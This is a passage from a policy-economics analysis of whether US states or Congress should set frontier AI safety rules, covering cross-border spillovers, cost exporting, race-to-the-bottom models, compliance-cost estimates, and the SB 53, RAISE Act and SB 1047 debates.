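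No one knows whether the marginal cost of AI safety is convex. It might be, because publishing a safety framework costs a large developer almost nothing, testing costs more, and protecting a model against a foreign intelligence service could require rebuilding the company's data centers and slowing down its research. But some costs come mostly at the start. Once a developer has built a secure facility and hired a testing team, protecting or testing one more model may be fairly cheap.

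The loss depends heavily on how fast cost rises with strictness. If total cost in the benefit-share model rose with the fourth power of strictness instead of the square, marginal cost would be convex. California would then choose a rule about half as strict as the best one, and the loss would fall from 77 to 36 percent. If total cost rose with the power 1.5, marginal cost would be concave, and the loss would be 96 percent. Such a wide range, with the same benefit share throughout, is a good reason not to treat 77 percent as an estimate.

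It is also unclear whether the benefit of an AI rule rises steadily with its strictness. Banzhaf and Chupp could rely on research showing that health damage rises almost in proportion to pollution, so each ton removed was worth about the same as the last. Preventing an AI catastrophe may instead require a rule to reach some threshold of strictness. A safeguard that stops nine attempts to steal a model and fails on the tenth might be worth little more than no safeguard. If there is such a threshold, a state that goes 12 percent of the way might achieve almost nothing.

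The simulation also assumed that the federal government would set the best uniform price, which Congress has never done. Sulfur dioxide permit prices had ranged from $100 to $1,600 in the years before the study. The 0.2 percent loss therefore measures the harm from uniformity and does not measure how well Congress would choose the level of an AI rule.

In *Federalism and Interstate Environmental Externalities*, Revesz (1996) points out that the federal government can deal with spillovers by limiting how much pollution crosses a border, while an upwind state could still choose dirty air for itself. Such a limit can't be applied to a frontier model at a state's border, because the model is the same in every state. A federal rule aimed only at harm to other states would have to regulate the model itself, and so would also decide how safe Californians were.

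### Evidence that states discount outsiders

The simulated states ignored everyone outside their borders, but real states may not. Economists have tested whether real states do by looking for extra pollution in places where the harm falls on people elsewhere. *Environmental Federalism*, a survey by Millimet (2013), covers much of this research.

Helland and Whitford compared factories' reported toxic emissions between 1987 and 1996. Emissions into air and water were significantly higher in counties on a state border, and the difference was larger on eastern borders. Since winds in most of the United States blow from the west, much of the air pollution from a factory on a state's eastern edge drifts into the next state.

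Sigman's evidence better separates the effect of state control from the effect of geography. She used measurements from 501 river stations between 1973 and 1995, when states gained the authority to run programs under the federal Clean Water Act at different times. Water quality downstream of a state fell by 4 percent once the state had that authority. On rivers that form a border, water quality fell by 6 percent if at least one of the two states had that authority. The rivers' locations did not change, so location alone cannot explain the declines.

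Morehouse and Rubin (2026), in *Downwind and Out*, found that coal plants were disproportionately built where less of the home county or state lay downwind. A company might build near a border because plants need water and borders often follow rivers, but it has no engineering reason to prefer a site where the wind carries pollution across the border. Half of the coal plants' emissions left the state within six hours. The pattern did not appear for natural gas plants, which pollute less.

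The effect on siting was modest. In a 2021 version of the study, Morehouse and Rubin reported that 54 percent of 515 coal plants had a smaller area of their state downwind than upwind, about 21 more plants than the 50 percent expected by chance. The pattern was clearer within counties, at 58 percent. The test cannot show whether officials steered plants toward the border or companies chose to build there to avoid trouble with regulators.

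Other evidence points the other way. Millimet reports that Konisky and Woods found no meaningful drop in clean-air inspections in counties that border another state, and no sign that regulators went easier on facilities that discharge into interstate rivers. Banzhaf and Chupp summarize a study by List and Gerking that found no evidence that total air emissions rose when the Reagan administration gave states significant responsibility. Banzhaf and Chupp suggest that federal limits may already have been so lax that states had no reason to relax enforcement further.

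These findings are compatible if states favor their own residents when deciding where a plant may go and how much it may emit, but then inspect all plants in much the same way. The pollution studies would then be the better guide to AI legislation, because a safety statute sets the standard, and inspections come later.

Two studies in Millimet's survey help show how large the discount might be. Gray and Shadbegian studied 409 pulp and paper mills and found that benefits to people in other states influenced sulfur dioxide emissions a third as much as benefits at home. Perino and Talavera found that the acidity of a state's own rain had more than 20 times as much effect on the state's own sulfur emission standard as the acidity of rain in the northeastern states.

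If California gave outsiders a third of the weight it gives its own residents, it would act as though its benefit share were 41 percent, and the loss in the benefit-share model would fall from 77 to 34 percent. With a weight of one twentieth, the loss would be about 70 percent. The second weight is more relevant because the first comes from paper mills rather than legislatures, but both studies concern pollution, which voters may see differently from a mass-casualty attack. The AI statutes offer one small sign of concern for outsiders, since their definition of catastrophic risk counts deaths and injuries even if the victims live outside the state. However, a legislature can easily write such a definition and still choose a level of strictness that suits its own residents.

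### When spillovers do less damage

Some economists have built models in which states ignore outsiders and still reach an efficient result. In the best known, Ogawa and Wildasin's *Think Locally, Act Locally* (2007), many small jurisdictions compete for a fixed total amount of capital, such as factories. Each unit of capital does the same damage wherever it operates, and a fraction β of that damage also reaches every other jurisdiction.

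When a jurisdiction taxes capital, some factories move elsewhere, and a fraction β of their pollution drifts back. Each government therefore sets its tax at only 1 − β times the damage that a unit of capital does to local residents. These taxes put capital in the right places without help from a central government, even though they leave out the harm to everyone else. All jurisdictions suffer the fraction β of the damage wherever a factory is, so moving it changes only who suffers the remaining 1 − β, which is the part the tax covers.

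The result depends on total pollution being fixed, because local taxes can move factories but cannot change how many there are or how much each one pollutes. When Ogawa and Wildasin extend the model to tradable pollution permits, a national authority sets the total, and local governments affect only where the pollution occurs. A frontier AI model is close to the extreme case of β = 1, in which everyone is equally exposed wherever the developer is. Every state would then set a tax of zero, which would be efficient if the only question were where developers should locate, but a safety rule is meant to reduce the danger from each model. Their result is a better argument for letting states decide where data centers go, since the noise and the demand for water are mostly local.

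Köthenbürger, by contrast, shows in *Revisiting the “Decentralization Theorem”* (2007) that larger spillovers can narrow the gap between central and local provision, even though one would expect them to make central control more attractive. This happens when local governments provide more of the public good than the central government does, because everyone gains more from local provision as more of it spills over.

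Frontier AI currently fits that description, because only states have enacted safety statutes. If California's rule makes a model safer, people in the other 49 states benefit at California's expense. This spillover makes California's rule too weak, but it also makes the rule valuable to the rest of the country while no federal rule exists. It strengthens the case for replacing state laws with a well-chosen federal rule and weakens the case for removing them without a replacement.

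### Harm that crosses national borders

The benefit-share model also applies to countries. A pathogen would cross national borders, and a stolen model can be copied anywhere. Congress answers to Americans, who are about 4 percent of the world's population. If the harm would fall evenly on everyone alive, a Congress that counted only American lives would forgo about 92 percent of the worldwide gain. California, with about half a percent of the world's people, would forgo about 99 percent. If the harm is measured in economic damage instead, the loss under a federal rule would be about 56 percent, because the United States produces about a quarter of the world's output.

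National governments do seem to neglect harm to foreigners. Sigman studied rivers in 49 countries between 1979 and 1996 and found more pollution just upstream of international borders. The effect appeared mainly outside the European Union, and Millimet notes that the Union's institutions may have limited it. Konisky and Woods found about 25 percent fewer clean-air inspections in counties on the Canadian border and about 50 percent fewer in those on the Mexican border, but no meaningful difference in counties next to another US state. Gray and Shadbegian, however, found lower sulfur dioxide emissions at paper mills near Canada, which Millimet attributes to the two countries' concern with acid rain along that border.

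The objection is sound, but it does not strengthen the case for state regulation. Congress has a larger benefit share than any state, whether one counts harm to Americans or to everyone, so on this ground alone it should choose a stricter rule than a state that faces the same costs. The objection does show that moving the decision to Washington would not deal with spillovers completely. Only an agreement between countries could give governments a reason to pursue the rest of the worldwide benefit.

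## Costs that cross state lines

A state tends to regulate too little when its residents bear the costs of a rule but outsiders share the benefits. It may regulate too much when it can export costs, meaning that the costs of its rule fall mostly on people outside the state. New York and Illinois export costs on a small scale by charging large frontier developers for part of the cost of running their schemes, since the companies most likely to pay are headquartered in California.

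### How one government makes outsiders pay

Gordon (1982), in *An Optimal Taxation Approach to Fiscal Federalism*, worked out the problem for taxes and public services. He assumed that every local government serves its own residents faithfully and takes other governments' policies as given. He then compared the choices they would make separately with the choices they would make if they counted everyone's welfare. The comparison gave him seven effects on non-residents that a local government ignores:

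- Non-residents may pay some of its taxes.
- Non-residents may use some of its public services.
- Congestion elsewhere may change as people and businesses move.
- Other governments may gain or lose tax revenue as business moves.
- Other governments may have to pay more or less to provide their own services.
- Prices may shift in favor of its residents, as they can when a country imposes a tariff.
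- The effects on outsiders may fall mainly on the rich or mainly on the poor.

The first effect leads governments to overuse the taxes that outsiders pay, such as sales taxes and taxes on commuters' wages. Gordon thought the problem might be substantial for corporate income taxes. The second effect leads them to provide too few services, and sometimes the two errors cancel out. People from the suburbs use a city's services without voting there, but they also pay its sales and wage taxes. If the city considers raising both taxes and services, it ignores both the extra taxes these people would pay and the benefits they would get, which may be roughly equal.

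Legal scholars have described a similar bias in product liability, the law that makes manufacturers pay for injuries from defective goods. When a resident sues an out-of-state manufacturer, a state can be generous to the plaintiff at little cost to itself, because the manufacturer usually charges one price nationwide and customers in every state pay for the award. If a state kept awards low, its residents would still pay those prices but would receive less when injured, so every state has a reason to favor plaintiffs.

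California has a liability rule of this kind for AI. Under it, a defendant who developed or used an AI system cannot escape liability by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously, according to National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026). But many of the developers people might sue are based in California, so California shifts less of the cost to other states than another state would with the same rule.

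### Adding the cost share to the model

The benefit-share model assumed that a state bears the whole cost of its rule. Now let *b* be the state's cost share, the fraction of the rule's nationwide cost that falls inside the state. The legislature maximizes *aBs* − *bcs*²/2. It stops where another unit of strictness brings its residents as much benefit as cost, so that *aB* = *bcs*, and therefore chooses

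*s* = (*a*/*b*)(*B*/*c*) = (*a*/*b*)*s*\*.

At that level the country's net gain is (*B*²/2*c*)[1 − (1 − *a*/*b*)²], so it loses a fraction (1 − *a*/*b*)² of what it could have gained. That fraction depends only on the ratio of the two shares.

The table uses the same illustrative numbers as before, so the best rule is again 10 units strict.

| State | *a* | *b* | Strictness chosen | Nationwide benefit | Nationwide cost | Net gain to the state | Net gain to the country |
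|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosts most developers | 12% | 60% | 2 units | $200 million | $20 million | $12 million | $180 million |
| Has equal shares | 9% | 9% | 10 units | $1 billion | $500 million | $45 million | $500 million |
| Has almost no developers | 4% | 1% | 40 units | $4 billion | $8 billion | $80 million | −$4 billion |

The state that hosts most developers chooses a rule one fifth as strict as the best rule for the country, and the country loses 64 percent of the attainable gain. The state with equal shares of the benefits and costs chooses the best rule for the country, even though 91 percent of both fall elsewhere. Its residents receive 9 percent of the country's net gain at every level of strictness, so the same rule maximizes their gain and the country's.

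The state with almost no developers makes its rule four times too strict. Its residents gain $80 million, but the country loses $4 billion compared with having no rule. A state's rule leaves the country worse off than no rule whenever *a*/*b* is greater than 2.

This last result holds only if the small state's rule binds developers nationwide. Companies are unlikely to maintain different safety practices in different states, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?*, so a strict rule in one state could have that effect. If developers could follow the rule only in the state that made it, most of the costs would stay there, and the legislature would have to take them into account. A developer might also stop serving a state with 4 percent of the population to avoid $8 billion in costs, which limits how much a small state can demand.

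### Who pays for a rule on frontier developers

No one has measured *b* for any AI statute. It can differ from the share of developers that a state hosts, because the people a rule burdens may live far from the company's headquarters. The developer's shareholders pay for compliance work at first, and many of them live in other states. Employees who own stock are more likely to live nearby. If the company raises its prices, its customers pay. If it releases a model late, people all over the country wait for it.

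A rule that shrinks the industry also reduces the host state's tax revenue. California, for example, taxes the salaries and stock gains of people who work for developers there. If a developer moves to Texas, Texas gains much of the economic activity that California loses. California's legislators have reason to worry about this shift even though it is not a loss to the country as a whole.

Costs to users bring a state's share of a rule's costs closer to its share of the benefits, because its shares of users and of potential victims both depend on its population. Suppose that a fraction *u* of the cost falls on users in proportion to population, and the rest falls on other states. The state's cost share is then *ua*, and it makes its rule 1/*u* times as strict as the best one. If three quarters of the cost fell on users, the rule would be a third too strict, and the country would lose only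 11 percent of the attainable gain. The rule would be worse than no rule only if less than half of the cost fell on users.

### The charge that states are exporting costs

Frazier (2025), a fellow at the University of Texas School of Law, told a House subcommittee that a model trained to meet one state's requirements will differ from one trained to meet another's, and that developers cannot afford 50 separate training runs. Any change a state forces on training therefore affects everyone, and people in other states bear "considerable costs" if it delays better education, health care or transportation. He would leave the development of frontier models to Congress and let states regulate how people use them. In *Blue States Plot to Defeat Trump's AI Policy Vision*, Frazier and Thierer accuse California, Colorado, Illinois and New York of trying to impose their will on the rest of the country.

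Frazier is right that a state cannot keep the effects of a training rule within its borders, but this applies to the added safety as well as the delay. Delay is also the burden that states are least able to shift to other states. If a New York rule held up a new model nationwide, New Yorkers would wait as long as everyone else, so their legislature would feel its proportional share of that burden.

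The cost of an audit is easier to shift to other states, because it falls mainly on the developer's owners and staff. The three statutes provide some evidence that states respond to this. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the earlier, stricter California bill required annual independent audits and incident reports within 72 hours, with penalties of up to 30 percent of computing costs for repeat violations. California dropped all of these from SB 53, but New York and Illinois later adopted the 72-hour deadline, and Illinois also adopted the audits.

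Unlike the benefit-share model, the two-share model correctly predicts that the state with the most developers will have the weakest law. However, the actual differences between the laws are far smaller than the gap between 2 and 40 units in the table. Three statutes are also too few to rule out other explanations. For example, Illinois legislated last and could build on the other two laws.

### What the rules cost

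The trade group CCIA estimates in *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025) that preemption would improve the federal budget by $600 billion through 2035. CCIA lobbies for companies including Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google, according to CFO Dive. Trevor Wagener, the group's chief economist, attributes $39 billion of the gain to cheaper government contracts. He assumes that AI makes workers who use it 15 percent more productive and that uniform rules would raise its use among professional-services contractors by 20 percent. Multiplying the two gives a 3 percent saving on $1.3 trillion of contracts.

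The remaining $561 billion is extra tax revenue. Wagener takes a Penn Wharton forecast that AI will raise US output by 1.5 percent by 2035, or about $659 billion in that year, and credits the entire increase to preemption. In effect, he assumes that AI would add nothing to the economy for a decade if states kept their laws. If preemption instead raised AI's contribution by 20 percent, the figure he uses for contractors, the extra revenue would be at most about $112 billion.

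Six months earlier, CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025) estimated the savings at up to $269 billion. Wagener assumed a larger productivity gain for contractors than in the later version, 25 percent, but a much smaller effect on the economy, $1.2 trillion over ten years rather than about $3.2 trillion. Both versions credit the whole effect to preemption. Neither estimates what companies spend to comply with state laws or subtracts the harm those laws might prevent. Both also cover state AI laws of every kind, so they are a poor guide to the cost of rules for a few frontier developers.

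Estimates for a single developer are much smaller. Rinehart (2025), in *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, asked several large language models to read the RAISE Act and estimate the hours of work it would require. The estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 in each later year. California's economists used a wage of $100.61 an hour for lawyers when they estimated the cost of new privacy rules. At that rate, the highest first-year estimate comes to about $283,000, or less than 0.06 percent of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold.

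These numbers are guesses by language models about the June 2025 bill, which New York later amended. Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, had tried the method on a proposed federal reporting rule for AI developers. Three chatbots gave first-year figures of 280, 380 and 1,140 hours, while the government's estimate implied 333 hours for each company. He called all such estimates "heroic". Official estimates can also be badly wrong. The Government Accountability Office found one that was more than 12 million hours too high.

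Much larger figures in the debate come from rules that cover far more companies. Crenshaw, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, cites a California privacy rule on algorithms that is projected to cost more than half a billion dollars. California's economists assumed that the underlying privacy law covers 52,326 businesses. Crenshaw also reports that 65 percent of small businesses worry about the cost of conflicting AI laws, but small businesses do not train frontier models.

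Nobody seems to have published a measured cost of complying with SB 53, which has been in force since January 2026. The added cost is probably modest because the major developers had already published safety frameworks voluntarily, according to California legislative findings quoted in *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026), a dataset of safety rules and cases. The law's added benefit may be modest for the same reason. The New York State Senate's *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn’t Cut States off*, a reply to Frazier and Thierer, calls the costs of regulation "relatively modest" and points out that neither man estimates them. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from AEI, the free-market institute that published Rinehart's estimates, describes mandated transparency as "the right starting point".

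A count of staff hours leaves out delay, which could cost far more. A company with $500 million in yearly revenue earns about $1.4 million a day, so losing one day's sales would cost nearly five times the highest paperwork estimate. But SB 53 is unlikely to cause long delays, because it lets a developer release a model without waiting for the state's approval.

### Have conflicting rules appeared?

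Companies also complain about a patchwork of state laws that differ so much that complying with all of them becomes expensive. This could happen even if each law were sensible on its own. Americans for Prosperity's *AFP Federal AI Preemption Coalition Letter* (January 2026) cites "growing regulatory fragmentation" as a reason for Congress to preempt certain state AI laws temporarily. In Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress’s Hands* (2026), Andy Jung of the think tank TechFreedom argues that preemption gets harder as states keep adopting different laws.

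Some differences between state laws cost developers little, since they can meet two reporting deadlines by following the shorter one. Complying would be much harder if one state required a test that another prohibited.

*When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* (Fu and Phillips-Robins, September 2025), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, concluded that the feared chaos of conflicting state rules had not appeared. States passed 107 AI laws in 2024, but most were narrow, and many covered particular uses such as fake sexual images and political advertising. Only Colorado had imposed extensive duties on developers, in an act meant to prevent discrimination by AI systems. Fu and Phillips-Robins still thought serious conflicts could arise. They also considered model development the strongest case for federal rules, because it is a national industry with large economies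 of scale.

In 2014, Vermont, a small state, passed a law requiring labels on genetically modified food, most of which came from companies elsewhere. Less than a month after the law took effect, Congress replaced it with a much weaker federal standard. Congress can therefore stop a state from exporting costs, but food companies were worried about more than Vermont's law, because about half the states had been considering similar ones.

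The Carnegie finding still holds for frontier developers at the end of 2026. Colorado was the one outlier it identified, and according to Broadband Breakfast, the state replaced its act in May with a narrower law based on notices, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks in the three frontier statutes and in bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. Bloomberg Government's *New York’s RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come* calls the differences between New York's law and California's "modest". *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a client alert from the law firm Wiley, instead calls New York's law "another unique state standard", but its example is the difference in reporting deadlines, which costs developers little.

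The statutes could still diverge. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes that New York's regulators can write further rules, while California relies on recommendations to its legislature to keep definitions up to date. The clauses on equivalent federal standards, which Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) discusses, do not make a report to New York count in California, so they cannot reduce duplication until there is a federal standard to follow.

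The finding is less secure for laws on how people use AI. In January, Hyperdimensional's newsletter article *The AI Patchwork Emerges* (2026) judged a true patchwork "perhaps even likely" because states were considering several approaches to subjects such as algorithmic pricing. Connecticut has since enacted a broad AI law over CCIA's objection that it would fragment the market. In December, CCIA (2026) described state AI regulation as expanding. But Brennen (2026), in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, reports that states had enacted 109 AI laws by July 1, compared with 121 by the same date in 2025, and that the number of states enacting them had fallen from 39 to 29. He suggests that federal pressure may have discouraged some states. If so, the absence of serious conflict is weaker evidence of what states would do if the federal government stopped threatening to override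 them.

### Why courts rarely stop cost exporting

The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce between the states. The Supreme Court infers from this that states may not interfere too much with interstate commerce even when Congress has passed no law, a doctrine called the dormant Commerce Clause. It mainly prohibits discrimination, such as a tax that only out-of-state developers must pay. Under a second test, from the 1970 case *Pike v. Bruce Church*, a court can strike down an even-handed law if its burden on interstate commerce clearly exceeds its local benefits.

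In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), pork producers challenged a California law that bans the sale of pork from farms that confine breeding pigs too tightly. California imports nearly all of its pork, so most of the farms that had to change were in other states, though Californian shoppers could also expect higher prices. The Supreme Court let the law stand and rejected the argument that a state law is almost always invalid if its practical effect is to control business in other states. The justices disagreed about the *Pike* test. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that judges have no way to weigh the producers' money against the voters' moral views. Four justices would have let the producers try to prove that the burden was excessive.

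Frazier argues that the decision does not protect state rules on frontier models. He says the pork law let producers keep much of their existing process and did not change the product, whereas a rule on training changes the model that everyone receives. This argument would be stronger against a law dictating how to train a model than against the three statutes, which rely on disclosure, reporting and audits. Those statutes also treat in-state and out-of-state developers alike, so the ban on discrimination would probably not affect them.

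To apply the *Pike* test to an AI safety law, a judge would have to compare the cost to developers with the value of preventing a catastrophe that has never happened. Even a judge who knew both numbers could only uphold the law or strike it down. Under a rule one and a half times as strict as the best one, the country loses 25 percent of the attainable gain, but it would lose all of it if a court struck the rule down and nothing replaced it. Gordon similarly warned that forbidding a tax that falls on outsiders could leave the rate too low, and suggested that the central government might set a maximum rate instead. Congress could set a ceiling on how strict state AI rules may be, but a court cannot.

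## Mobile developers and the race to the bottom

In a race to the bottom, states compete for mobile firms by setting weaker rules than they would choose together. This is a different problem from spillovers because it can happen even when all the harm stays inside the state that allows it. If Ohio lures a factory from Indiana by letting it pollute a lake wholly within Ohio, Indiana loses a taxpayer but its water gets no dirtier. Revesz also describes the opposite case, in which a state keeps its own air clean by encouraging tall smokestacks near its border. Its neighbors suffer a spillover, but no state has weakened its rules to attract a company.

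### When competition works

The economist Charles Tiebout argued in 1956 that competition between local governments could be good. People would choose a town much as shoppers choose a store. Families who wanted good schools and would pay for them would gather in one town, and people who preferred low taxes in another. Agrawal, Brueckner and Brülhart (2024), in *Fiscal Federalism in the Twenty-First Century*, explain that free movement isn't enough to produce this sorting. When residents vote on services, they may settle in mixed towns of the wrong size. The evidence is also mixed. Rhode and Strumpf found that American communities had become more alike over time, though sorting should have made them more different, while Banzhaf and Walsh found that people did move into areas where toxic pollution had fallen.

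Tiebout's mechanism does little for frontier AI, because a family cannot escape the harm from a stolen model by moving to a stricter state. Companies can move, but competition for them does not necessarily lower standards.

In their 1988 article *Economic Competition Among Jurisdictions*, Oates and Schwab imagined many small jurisdictions whose residents are all alike. Capital, such as factories and machines, can move freely and earns the same return *r* everywhere. Output per worker is *f*(*k*, *α*), where *k* is capital per worker and *α* is the pollution that the jurisdiction allows per worker. After the owners of capital take their return, each resident has *f*(*k*, *α*) − *rk* from local production, including any revenue from taxing capital.

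Residents gain from more capital until its marginal product equals *r*, so they should not tax it. They gain from a laxer pollution standard until the extra output, *f*_α, equals the compensation they would want for the extra pollution. A planner acting for the whole country would also leave capital untaxed and choose the same standard. A lax standard would attract capital and raise wages, but residents already weigh those gains against dirtier air.

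Now suppose that the jurisdiction taxes capital at a rate *t*, perhaps because it has no other way to pay for schools. Each unit of capital it attracts brings in *t* of revenue beyond what the capital costs. Residents therefore accept pollution until the compensation they would want equals

*f*_α + *t*(d*k*/d*α*),

where d*k*/d*α* is the capital that a slightly laxer standard attracts. The added term makes the standard too lax. For the country as a whole this revenue is no gain, because the same capital was paying tax in the place it left.

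Divided electorates can also distort the choice of pollution standard. If most voters work and the rest live on savings, the workers receive all of the higher wages from a looser standard but share the pollution with everyone, so they vote for a standard that is too lax. If most voters live on savings, they vote for one that is too strict.

### A race in numbers

Suppose that companies plan to build a total of ten data centers across State A and State B, and that each one pays its host state $20 million a year in taxes. The backup generators burn diesel, and the exhaust harms only people nearby. Each data center causes $2 million a year in harm under a strict rule and $10 million under a lax one. Complying with the strict rule costs the company $3 million, so the rule is well worth having. The companies divide the data centers equally if the states have the same rule, and otherwise build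 them all in the state with the lax rule. Each legislature judges a rule by the state's tax revenue minus the harm to its residents.

| | State B is strict | State B is lax |
|---|---|---|
| State A is strict | A gets $90 million, B gets $90 million | A gets nothing, B gets $100 million |
| State A is lax | A gets $100 million, B gets nothing | A gets $50 million, B gets $50 million |

Each state does better with the lax rule whatever the other does, so both choose it. Each ends up with $50 million when it could have had $90 million. The companies save $30 million between them, but the states lose $80 million, so the country is $50 million worse off.

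The outcome depends on how much tax each data center pays. If each paid less than $18 million, a strict state with a strict neighbor would have no reason to relax its rule. If each paid less than $10 million, each state would prefer the strict rule whatever its neighbor did. If each paid less than $2 million, a data center would be a burden to its state even under the strict rule, and each state would want an even stricter rule to push data centers across the border.

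That last possibility resembles a result in *Competition in Regional Environmental Policies When Plant Locations Are Endogenous* (Markusen, Morey and Olewiler, 1995). The paper models two regions and a single firm with market power, which can run a plant in each region, serve both from one plant, or shut down. If residents dislike pollution enough, the regions keep raising their environmental taxes until the firm has left both. If residents mind it less, the regions usually undercut each other's taxes. Frontier AI has only a few large companies, so it is closer to this model than to Oates and Schwab's, in which many small jurisdictions compete for capital. Theory alone therefore cannot establish whether competition for developers would make rules too weak or too strict.

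### Revesz and his critics

In a 1992 article, Revesz argued that there is no reason to presume a race to the bottom. States compete for industry much as companies compete for customers, and models such as Oates and Schwab's suggest that the result is usually efficient. He added that federal environmental standards would not end a harmful race if one existed, because states would respond by "competing on some other margin", as Ferejohn (2000) summarizes the point in *The Political Economy of Pollution Control in a Federal System*. A state that could no longer offer lax pollution rules might offer low taxes or weak workplace rules. To stop this, the federal government would need exclusive control over regulation and taxation, which Revesz regarded as an attack on federalism.

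The data-center example supports his view that competition can be efficient if states are free to cut taxes. Relaxing the generator rule saves a company $3 million and costs residents $8 million. A $3 million tax cut is worth the same to the company but costs residents only $3 million. Each state should therefore keep the strict rule and compete on taxes. States might keep cutting taxes until each data center paid only $2 million, enough to cover the harm it causes. The companies would then keep $180 million that the states could have collected, but the air would be clean.

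However, the example weakens his argument that federal standards are futile. If a federal standard makes states compete on taxes instead of pollution, that is an improvement, although the states must still replace the lost revenue or cut services.

Swire (1996), in *The Race to Laxity and the Race to Undesirability*, objected that people use "race to the bottom" to mean either that competition weakens rules or that it makes people worse off. Scholars of company law, for example, agreed that states had loosened their rules to persuade businesses to incorporate there. William Cary thought managers gained at the expense of shareholders. Ralph Winter replied that investors would avoid companies incorporated in states with bad rules, so competition would push states toward good ones. Similarly, Revesz and Swire both expect competition to weaken most environmental rules, but Revesz expects people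 to benefit, and Swire often does not.

Swire's reason is that the models assume officials weigh every cost and benefit perfectly and serve their citizens faithfully. In practice, an official can count the jobs in a new factory but may have no good estimate of the illness it will cause, and industry may have more influence than the residents who breathe the pollution. These problems would probably be worse for frontier AI. California knows how much income tax it collects from developers' employees, but nobody knows how much a safety rule reduces the chance of a catastrophe. Swire also recognized that local opposition can make rules stricter and people worse off by blocking facilities whose total benefits exceed their costs.

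In 1997, law professor Kirsten Engel published a survey of state regulators and others involved in environmental policy in response to Revesz. Many reported that their states had relaxed standards to attract or keep industry. Studies of where companies build plants had found that environmental rules made little difference. If both findings are right, states gave up environmental quality but gained few factories. But the survey may overstate the role of competition, because a regulator who has lost an argument with the governor's office may blame competition for a decision that had other causes.

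### Looking for a race in the data

Economists and political scientists have also tested whether states respond to each other's rules. Per Fredriksson and Daniel Millimet used data on what industry in each state spent on pollution control from 1977 to 1994. They found that states tended to become stricter when a neighbor that was already strict did so, while lax neighbors had little effect.

Konisky (2007), in *Regulatory Competition and Environmental Enforcement*, examined how vigorously states enforced federal rules on air pollution, water pollution and hazardous waste from 1985 to 2000. He compared each state with its competitors for investment. In a race to the bottom, a state would relax its enforcement when its competitors were laxer, but would not tighten it when they were stricter. Konisky found that states did respond to their competitors, but not in this lopsided way.

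A newer study, Konisky and Woods's *The Environmental Race to the Bottom, Revisited*, did find the lopsided pattern. It covered 35 years of state enforcement of federal rules on surface mining and air pollution. For mining, the pattern was stronger under Republican presidents. It would therefore be wrong to conclude from the 2007 study that races do not happen, though the newer results may not apply to the programs that only the 2007 study covered.

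*An Environmental Race to the Bottom* (Woods, 2021) looked at legislation instead of enforcement. Many states have passed laws that forbid their own environmental agencies to regulate pollution more strictly than federal law requires, and Woods found that economic competition between states helped these laws spread. Such a law turns the federal floor into a ceiling in that state, so if a federal AI law set only a floor, states might still not go beyond it.

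These studies cannot easily establish why one state follows another, because several explanations predict that states' policies will move together. Millimet lists three: officials may be competing for business, one state's pollution may change what its neighbor needs to do, or voters may judge their leaders by comparison with other states. He also notes that officials' beliefs about whether companies would move matter more than whether they actually would, so states may compete for companies that would never have moved and fail to compete for companies that could easily leave.

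### Home-state rules and market-access rules

A factory can usually escape a state's pollution rule by moving out of the state, and still sell its goods there. A frontier developer can do the same if the state has written a home-state rule, which binds firms located in the state, but not if it has written a market-access rule, which binds firms that do business in the state wherever they are located.

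Child labor laws in the early twentieth century were home-state rules. A northern state could forbid children to work in its own factories, but owners could move production to the South and ship the goods back. Swire describes how fear of such moves slowed reform in the North until Congress set a national minimum, which the Supreme Court upheld in 1941.

Credit cards are a more recent example. In the 1970s, a bank in Omaha charged cardholders in Minnesota up to 18 percent interest, as Nebraska allowed, although Minnesota's limit was 12 percent. In *Marquette National Bank v. First of Omaha* (1978), the Supreme Court ruled that federal banking law let a national bank charge customers in any state the rate its home state allowed. South Dakota removed its limit in 1980, and Citibank moved its credit card business there from New York the following year. Delaware removed its limits in 1981 and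 attracted other large banks. New York could no longer protect its residents with an interest cap, because a bank in South Dakota could lend to them at a higher rate. This was a race to weaker rules, but economists dispute whether it hurt borrowers, since caps also discourage banks from lending to risky customers.

States could compete in this way because, under federal law, a bank's location determined which state's rules applied. If Congress passed a law requiring frontier developers to obey only the safety rules of their home state, states would have the same incentive to compete for AI developers. A state with no developers could attract them by offering the weakest rules in the country, and people in the other 49 states would have to live with the result.

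Under a home-state rule, a developer gains by moving if complying with the state's rule costs more per year than being located elsewhere. Under a market-access rule, moving saves nothing, and the developer gains by withdrawing from the state's market only if complying costs more per year than the profit from customers there.

A developer with $500 million in yearly revenue, all from American customers and spread across the states in proportion to population, would earn about $30 million of it in New York. If a tenth of that is profit, leaving New York would cost the developer $3 million a year. The highest estimate Rinehart obtained for first-year paperwork costs under New York's bill was about $283,000, less than a tenth as much. A state with one percent of the population would have less leverage, since leaving it would cost only $500,000 a year.

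The three frontier AI statutes resemble market-access rules because none of them depends on where a developer has its headquarters. This limits what other states can offer developers to relocate. Montana, for example, passed a "Right to Compute" act in 2025 that restricts its government's power to regulate computing. A frontier developer that moved to Montana would still have to obey California's law if it sold its models to Californians.

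### OpenAI's letter and Wiener's reply

The argument over SB 1047 depended partly on this distinction. On August 21, 2024, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, to oppose it (OpenAI 2024). Kwon warned that the bill would lead "world-class engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state". He also endorsed Representative Zoe Lofgren's warning that companies might incorporate elsewhere or decide not to release models in California.

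According to Fortune (2024), Wiener called this a "tired argument", because the bill would apply to any business offering services to Californians, even one based in another state.

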